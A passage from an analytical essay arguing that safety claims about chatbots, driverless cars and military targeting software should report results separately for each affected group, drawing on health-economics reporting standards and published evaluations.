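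The low-resource languages in that test were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so it doesn't show how the models do in other low-resource languages. *LSR* (2026) reports that safety research has largely neglected Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, although health and legal services in Nigeria and Ghana already use leading models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives one of the few available figures, an unsafe rate of 24% for one set of Yoruba prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. This figure is weak because it is based on six unsafe answers out of 25, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 45%. A grading model labelled the six answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked them.

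Grading errors can create an apparent safety gap between languages or hide a real one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave their graders the same answers in English and five translations. The safety verdicts from one grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched across languages 94% of the time for violent and similar content, but 80% of the time for regulated advice and automated decisions. Machine translation may explain some of the differences. Testers therefore need native speakers to check a sample of both the prompts and the labels before publishing a comparison between languages.

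### Children and people in distress

A chatbot often has no indication that its user is a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, with and without signs of the child's age. Hints that the user was a child raised the models' scores by 9 to 47%, and stating the age raised them by another 10 to 30%. A test that always states the age will therefore overestimate how well the model answers children who don't mention their age. Answer quality also fell by up to almost one point on a five-point scale during longer conversations.

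Some children at risk from a chatbot never use it. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help adults manipulate or isolate a child, and whether they make children emotionally dependent on the model. Seven leading models failed between 2% and 58% of the time, and they had different weaknesses. A parent worried about a lonely daughter's attachment to a chatbot would need the result for dependence, because a model could score well overall by refusing to help predatory adults.

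People in distress need a model to respond properly to a crisis as well as recognise it. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models against criteria that clinicians wrote. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one necessary step, such as naming the right crisis service. A score based on recognition alone would count all of those conversations as successes.

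Chatbots can also be too cautious with people who have milder problems. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 written cases. They recognised most of the emergencies but missed some, and they often recommended urgent care for less urgent problems. A single accuracy figure combines these two errors, even though a missed emergency can be fatal and an unnecessary referral usually takes up an afternoon.

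*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) points out that people often reveal distress gradually or indirectly, but most tests put it in a single message. It cites a study of messages in which recognizing the suicide risk required cultural knowledge. GPT-5 mentioned the risk in only 41.7% of its replies, though that was up from 8.3% for the older GPT-4o. According to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), nobody has shown that any of these clinical tests of general chatbots predicts what happens to high-risk users in real life.

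### A better score and a worse result for one user in five

Suppose a laboratory updates its model. For 80% of users, the share of harmful answers falls from 1% to 0.5%. For the other 20%, who write in a less common language, it rises from 5% to 6%. If everybody receives the same number of answers, the pooled rate falls from

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

to

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 6% = 1.6%

The laboratory can truthfully report 11% fewer harmful answers, but that figure doesn't show that the risk to one user in five rose by a fifth. Out of every million answers across all users, the number of harmful ones these users receive rose from 10,000 to 12,000, while the number everyone else receives fell from 8,000 to 4,000. Before the update, these users were five times as likely as the others to get a harmful answer, and now they are twelve times as likely.

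The pooled result also depends on how much of the test comes from the smaller group.

| Smaller group's share of test answers | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 35% lower |
| 20% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 11% lower |
| One third | 2.3% | 2.3% | None |
| 40% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 4% higher |

A test with few prompts in the less common language would show the largest improvement, because it mostly leaves out the users for whom the model got worse. But if those users send 40% of all messages, a score based on real traffic would show that the model became slightly more harmful. All four rows describe the same update, so a pooled score means little unless the laboratory also publishes the mix of users or prompts behind it.

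### Objections to splitting the results

A small sample of answers gives an uncertain result. If the laboratory tests 200 answers from the smaller group before the update and 200 after, it can expect about 10 harmful answers and then 12. The 95% range for the change would run from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 5.5, which is almost useless. With 10,000 answers each time, the range would be a rise of 0.4 to 1.6 points. That is a large test, but it is far easier to arrange than driving the billions of miles needed to compare deaths in small groups of road users, because a laboratory can generate extra answers in any language. It can also publish the number of answers and the range for each group.

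Recruiting more raters is harder than generating more answers. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used the DICES dataset to simulate two models and made one worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses. The cheapest designs that could reliably distinguish the models mostly used 40 to 100 raters per conversation. For small groups, Homan and colleagues used *multilevel models*, which estimate all the groups together and allow for each rater's habits and each conversation's content. These models make better use of sparse data, but they can't make up for raters who were never recruited.

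Comparing many groups will turn up some differences by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested for this by randomly shuffling the raters' demographic details and checking how often the shuffled groups looked as distinctive as the real ones. After they also corrected for the number of comparisons, only a few of the DICES results remained statistically significant. Choosing the groups in advance also reduces the risk of chance findings. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, defined beforehand by age, gender and ethnicity. The differences were real but modest. A Black rater would find an image more harmful than a White rater would about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

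Splitting results by group can also require sensitive personal data. The DICES raters gave consent, described themselves and could decline to answer, but Homan and colleagues still had to merge four Middle Eastern or North African raters with three others to keep them anonymous, so the study has no separate result for them. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem by grouping test prompts instead of users. For example, it can compare answers in Hindi and English, or answers to invented users aged 10 and 40, without knowing anybody's ethnicity.

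The last objection is that much of the disagreement between raters is noise. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline. The raters' backgrounds and values explained only about 2% of the variation in their ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. This result is a good reason not to guess somebody's opinion from their ethnicity. But an effect that is small on average can be large on particular subjects, as the reply about lynching shows.

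Oesterling and colleagues separate some of the noise from real disagreement by working out which features of a conversation lead each rater to call it unsafe. Some DICES raters had misunderstood the task and marked a reply as unsafe because the user had said something vile, a mistake that better instructions would fix. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, which the guidelines didn't clearly cover. Disagreements that remain after the instructions and guidelines are clarified are more likely to reflect different values.

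Oesterling and colleagues suggest extending the majority's rules to cover what underrepresented groups consider harmful. This would protect more people from answers they find harmful, but a model trained on the extended rules would probably refuse more harmless requests. For a published score, a laboratory can avoid choosing one group's standard by scoring the same answers according to the majority view in each group and publishing the rates side by side.

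## Writing a claim that names the people it covers

Health economists have a similar problem, because whether a treatment is worth its price depends on whose costs and benefits a study counts. They call this choice the study's *perspective* and expect each study to state it. *Rival perspectives in health technology assessment and other economic evaluations* traces guides to good practice back to at least 1980. In 1996 an American expert panel made stating the perspective one of the marks of a good study. The rules that followed are a useful model for safety claims, with the warning that authors often ignore them.

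### One treatment, two answers

The 1996 panel wanted studies to take a *societal perspective*, which covers all significant costs and health effects, whoever bears them. Only 29% of 1,163 studies published through 2005 did so, according to a review cited in *Recommendations for Conduct, Methodological Practices, and Reporting of Cost-effectiveness Analyses* (Sanders, Neumann and colleagues, 2016). Other authors said they had taken a societal perspective but left out transport, or the time of patients and carers.

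The Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, in a paper by Sanders and colleagues, recommended that every study report two standard analyses, called *reference cases*. One takes the perspective of the health care sector and counts medical costs, whether an insurer or the patient pays them. The other takes the societal perspective and adds travel, lost work, unpaid care and effects on areas such as schools, courts and the environment.

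A treatment can cost the health service much less than it costs society. Suppose a programme treats stroke patients at home, costs the health service $15,000 more per patient than usual care, and adds 0.3 *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs). A QALY is a year of life in full health, and years in poorer health count for less. The health service pays 15,000 / 0.3 = $50,000 per QALY. But a relative spends 1,500 hours looking after each patient. At $20 an hour that adds $30,000, so the cost to society is 45,000 / 0.3 = $150,000 per QALY. If the limit is $100,000 per QALY, the programme is worthwhile for the health service but not for society, because much of the cost falls on the relatives.

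A treatment can also look more cost-effective when a study counts the effects on society as a whole. In three studies of expensive treatments examined by Kim, Silver and colleagues (2020) in *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018*, the median cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) was $123,514 for the health care sector but $42,745 for society, which also gained from things like patients returning to work.

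The Second Panel designed an *impact inventory* to make omissions visible. It is a table with a row for each kind of consequence, a column for each perspective in which the analyst marks what the study includes, and a last column for the evidence. Analysts should complete it even if the study covers only health care, briefly explain why they left out any consequence, and name any they couldn't quantify. The relative's 1,500 hours would then have their own row, and a reader of the $50,000 figure could see that it excludes them.

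### What CHEERS adds, and how well authors comply

*Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) sets out a broader checklist, which authors in many journals use. Several of its 28 items match the choices behind a safety statistic. Authors describe which alternatives they compared (item 7) and which perspective they took (item 8), and explain why they chose them. Items 18 to 20 cover differences between subgroups, the distribution of effects across individuals, and uncertainty. Authors also describe any part that patients or the public played in designing the study (item 21) and whether it changed anything (item 25). The last two items cover funding, including the funder's role, and conflicts of interest.

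If authors haven't reported an item, they should write "Not reported" next to it so the gap stays visible. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage scoring the checklist, because nobody has validated a scoring system for it and the results could mislead. The checklist covers only how fully authors describe a study, not how well they did it.

Compliance is poor. Kim and colleagues looked at 7,605 studies published through 2018 and found that 20% didn't clearly state a perspective. Stated perspectives were sometimes wrong. The stated perspective was at least a limited societal one in 1,556 studies that used QALYs, but trained reviewers who checked which costs the studies included could find only 1,165 with such a perspective. Just 11 studies from 2017 and 2018, or 1.0%, contained an impact inventory, and 1.4% reported results from both perspectives.

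Those were the first two years after the Second Panel's advice, so authors may have improved since. However, *A Systematic Review of Cost-Effectiveness of Treating Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, from 2024, found that 9 of 46 studies stated no perspective and only two used both. Two-thirds of the 45 national guidelines that Kim and colleagues reviewed also recommend the narrower perspective of the health care sector or of whoever pays for care.

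### Which AI reporting tools name the people affected

The nearest equivalent for driverless cars is the *RAVE Checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation; Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). It makes 15 recommendations for studies that compare automated vehicles' crashes with human drivers'. Researchers must use matching units for both groups, say where the cars drove, deal with the main sources of uncertainty and discuss the study's limitations, but they don't have to give separate results for pedestrians, cyclists or any other group. Explaining why a study leaves out particular outcomes is "recommended" but not required.

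Scanlon and colleagues think it is too broad to ask whether a system is "safer than human drivers." They prefer to ask whether a driverless system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area. That question specifies the event, the baseline and the place, but the answer could be yes even if the cars hit more cyclists than human drivers do. The researchers say they gave priority to crashes that can injure vehicle occupants because most road safety work does. Six of the 15 worked for Waymo or Cruise, both driverless taxi companies, while others came from universities and insurers.

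The checklist helped prompt an international specification. The working draft, ISO's *Road vehicles*, excludes the ethics of the technology and any outcome other than a crash, so it wouldn't cover a blocked fire engine.

A safety case can cover many more kinds of harm, but under UL 4600 its author decides what "safe" means. Koopman and Widen note that the standard highly recommends adding up all the vehicle's risks. Such a total can hide a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

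AI developers mostly publish *model cards* or longer versions called system cards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards in 2019, wanted developers to break down test results by group, for example by age, sex or skin type. Those groups are represented in the test data, so a card could report on all of them and still omit people defrauded by someone using the model. Actual cards vary a lot, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that many lack basic details about how the developer tested the model.

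STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under it, developers explain which threat a test is relevant to, how people or another baseline scored, how uncertain the results are, and what would have proved their conclusions wrong. No item covers who would be harmed, though that is fairly obvious for a biological weapon. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes another standard format, starting from a review of what existing reports leave out and how those omissions affect the people who use the reports.

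The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Developers who sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. In the report, they must justify accepting the model's risks, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. They must also describe the model, its risks and its tests, but they don't have to list the people exposed. The code includes surveys of effects on vulnerable groups and talks with "affected stakeholders" among its examples of methods.

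The code also lets developers classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than another, which reduces some of their duties. They compare the models on a particular risk, without comparing how it affects different groups of people.

After a serious incident, developers must report the harm and the affected parties within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

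The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to name people in advance. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems to list the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. This list would be a good start for a safety claim, but it covers expected harm and doesn't compare the system with whatever it replaces, so it can't show that anyone is safer. The Act doesn't apply to military systems.

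| Tool | People the publisher has to name |
|---|---|
| CHEERS 2022 | The study population, and those whose costs and benefits count |
| RAVE checklist | None |
| Safety case under UL 4600 | Depends on how the author defines "safe" |
| Model cards, as proposed in 2019 | Groups represented in the test data |
| STREAM | None |
| EU code, description of risks and tests before release | None |
| EU code, after a serious incident | Those affected by the incident |
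| AI Act, Article 27 | Groups likely to be affected |

### A short statement for safety claims

No tool in the table covers everything that a reader needs to interpret the word "safer", but their requirements can be combined. The statement below is a new synthesis of them, not an existing standard. A publisher would give:

1. the parties whose risk the system could raise or lower
2. the event counted as harm
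3. the exposure by which the events are divided
4. the baseline, and the reason for choosing it
5. the result for each party, with the number of events and a range of uncertainty
6. the parties not measured, and why
7. who chose the measure, who supplied the data and who paid

For the third item, publishers should give events per mile. Miles per event can mislead, as they do in Tesla's comparison.

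The sixth item comes from the impact inventory. "Not measured" can mean that the publisher expected no effect, had no data or never looked, and readers should be able to tell which. The seventh lets readers see when the company that built the system also chose and paid for the test.

### The driverless taxi

Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes needs the fewest changes, because the company already publishes most of the figures. With the statement, it could read:

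> Up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars travelled 271.3 million miles on surface streets in five areas and were in 183 crashes that injured somebody. Average human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance in the same places, so Waymo had 82% fewer (95% range: 79 to 85%). The human figure includes an estimate for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo chose the measure, supplied the mileage and paid for the analysis.

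| Party | Injury crashes, Waymo against human drivers | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 against 93 | 93% (84 to 97%) |
| Cyclists | 9 against 65 | 86% (74 to 94%) |
| Motorcyclists | 8 against 43 | 82% (63 to 92%) |
| People in other vehicles | ____ | ____ (not reported separately) |
| Riders, per mile with a rider on board | ____ | ____ (occupied miles not published) |
| People waiting for emergency crews | ____ | ____ (delays are not crashes) |

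The ranges are somewhat too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark. The cyclists' row also needs a note that the benchmark from the insurers' study would predict only about 14 crashes, which is close enough to 9 that the difference could be chance.

The new version makes Waymo look better to pedestrians, since their 93% figure is larger than the headline one. It also shows that riders have no figure of their own, which few readers of the original would expect. Waymo could probably calculate one from its trip records. For people in other vehicles, the nearest substitute is the count of crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag opened, which was about 48% lower than for human drivers in four cities. Someone would have to collect new data on emergency delays for both human drivers and Waymo.

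### The targeting system

An army that says its software has made operations safer would have to leave much more blank. The best available figures are Airwars' counts for Somalia before and after the US military introduced Maven there. They would give this statement:

> In the two years after Maven arrived, 153 American strikes killed at least 79 civilians, or 0.52 per strike. In the two years before, 64 strikes killed at least 25, or 0.39 per strike. Airwars chose this measure and collected the reports, mostly from a distance. Too few strikes harmed civilians to show whether the risk per strike changed, and the rules on whom to attack were also loosened nine months before Maven arrived. One American strike before Maven killed up to 22 allied soldiers, but the figure for allied soldiers killed by American strikes after it arrived is missing. Also missing are the numbers of American soldiers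 killed in operations with Maven and in similar ones without it, and of civilians wrongly recorded as fighters. The number of strikes in which officers used Maven is secret.

The word "safer" is gone because the figures don't support it for any of these parties. Airwars would also have to disclose who funded its work, since readers need to know about a critic's funding as much as an army's.

An army could still make a narrower claim, such as that replacing raids with air strikes had protected its own soldiers, if it had the figures to support it. The announcement would also have to report any rise in expected civilian deaths. A commander who is embarrassed to report that rise has a reason to reconsider the policy.

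### The chatbot

A laboratory's claim that its new chatbot is safer than the last one covers too many dangers for a single statement. OpenAI's figures on suicide and self-harm are enough for one of them:

OpenAI estimates that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, its October 2025 update to GPT-5 gave 65% fewer answers that broke the company's guidelines than the August version. In a separate test on difficult conversations, clinicians found that the updated model gave 52% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed with one another in 71 to 77% of cases. These figures don't include separate results for children, users who went on to harm themselves, or people whom users harmed. OpenAI chose the measure, wrote the guidelines and assembled the network of clinicians.

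This is a claim about better answers, and a reader can see that nobody has counted injuries. OpenAI could partly fill in the result for children by testing the model with invented users of different ages, but the number of users who harmed themselves may remain unknown for years.

Dangers that haven't yet caused harm need a different kind of entry. For biological weapons, the counted event would be a test task that someone completes with the model's help, and the baseline would be people working without the model. The party at risk is the general public, including people who have never used a chatbot. The publisher should say that the result measures what an attacker could do, not how likely an attack is.

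### Does secrecy rule this out?

Commercial secrecy is a weak reason for withholding mileage data. Waymo publishes its mileage by small map areas instead of individual journeys, so outsiders can calculate crash rates without learning where any rider went. Its competitors could do the same, but Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that they knew of no other operator that did so as of December 2025.

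Some details are dangerous to publish, such as the tasks in a test on biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and print a statement from that body. They also give reasons not to rely on a company's word alone. For example, the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

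Armies have a stronger case for secrecy, because publishing which strikes used a particular program could help an enemy work out how to avoid it. But an enemy would learn very little from the number of civilians killed in a year, and an army could share the rest in confidence with outside investigators.

### Too little data, or too much text

Dividing results by party leaves fewer events in each group, which makes real differences harder to detect, as Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues rightly warn. But a publisher doesn't need much data to name a party and give a wide range. A cyclist can learn from the very wide range in the insurers' study that nobody knew yet whether Waymo's cars were safer for cyclists, which is more useful than an average dominated by other people's crashes. Sparse data isn't a good objection to the statement, because the statement doesn't require a firm result for every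 group before any safety claim can be made.

Length is a more practical worry. If only 1.0% of health economists filled in an inventory, busy press officers are unlikely to do better by choice, and most readers won't study a table. The Second Panel's answer was to put the main points in the journal article and the details in a technical appendix. A company could do the same with a short headline:

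> Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, and 93% fewer with pedestrians. Waymo hasn't published the risk per mile with a rider on board or measured delays to emergency crews.

The new claim is short enough for a press release. It may or may not change what readers believe, but researchers could easily test this. They could show the original claim to half of a sample and the new claim to the other half, then ask everyone whether Waymo has shown that a ride is safer for the passenger.

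### Measures chosen to flatter

A company can complete all seven items and still choose the event and the baseline that make it look best. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out that this gets easier as data accumulate, because there are more results to choose from. They recommend that developers publish their benchmarks, outcomes and methods before their cars have driven many miles, and that independent researchers review the results. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want developers to say whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong.

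A reader would want to know who paid for a study, because health economists have evidence that results vary with the source of funding. Kim and colleagues found a median of $18,000 per QALY in studies sponsored by drug and device companies and $31,000 in other studies, both from the health care perspective. This difference doesn't prove bias, because companies may mainly pay for studies of products they already expect to do well.

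Yet disclosure doesn't correct a flattering figure. *Economic evaluation of interventions for treatment-resistant depression* reports general agreement that a study's sponsor determines its perspective, as long as the authors state it. That is acceptable when several sponsors with different interests study the same drug. It is much less acceptable when one company holds all the data on its own cars or chatbot. This objection largely stands, so somebody other than the developer should choose the measure, or at least approve it beforehand.

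### If only total harm matters

Someone who thinks a system should be judged only by total harm can still use the statement, because they can add up the results for each party as long as no event has been counted twice. A reader given only the total cannot recover the separate results. The Second Panel likewise wanted analysts to report both a summary figure and its parts.

The one real drawback of reporting that a system kills more pedestrians is that the public might turn against it even if it saves 900 lives overall, and more people would then die. A publisher can reduce that danger by putting the total first and explaining it. Leaving out the pedestrians would also reduce it, but only by hiding from them a risk they bear. So judging systems by net harm can still be defended as a way to decide which ones to allow, but it isn't a good reason to publish less.

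### Who could require such statements

Experience in health economics suggests that expert advice won't be enough. Somebody has to be able to reject a claim that lacks the statement. Journal editors can do this for published studies, but most safety claims appear in press releases and on company websites.

The American regulator NHTSA already collects crash reports for driverless cars. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using evidence collected for one purpose to support a stronger claim. Crash reports can alert a regulator to a problem, but without mileage they can't show that a car is safer than a human driver. NHTSA could require operators to report their miles and count those with a rider on board separately, which would help fill the riders' row in Waymo's table. The ISO specification is still a working draft, so its drafters could also add results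 for each kind of road user.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission could use the wording of Article 27 to add a list of exposed groups to the report that developers send to the AI Office. Because the code is voluntary, developers could refuse to sign the revised version, but current signatories would find it awkward to object to naming the people they say they protect.

Neither body has power over armies, but the US Congress does. It already requires the report in which the Pentagon acknowledged the civilian deaths in Yemen. Congress could require the same report to state, at least in a classified annex, whether software had proposed each target. It would also have to pay for enough investigators to count the dead.
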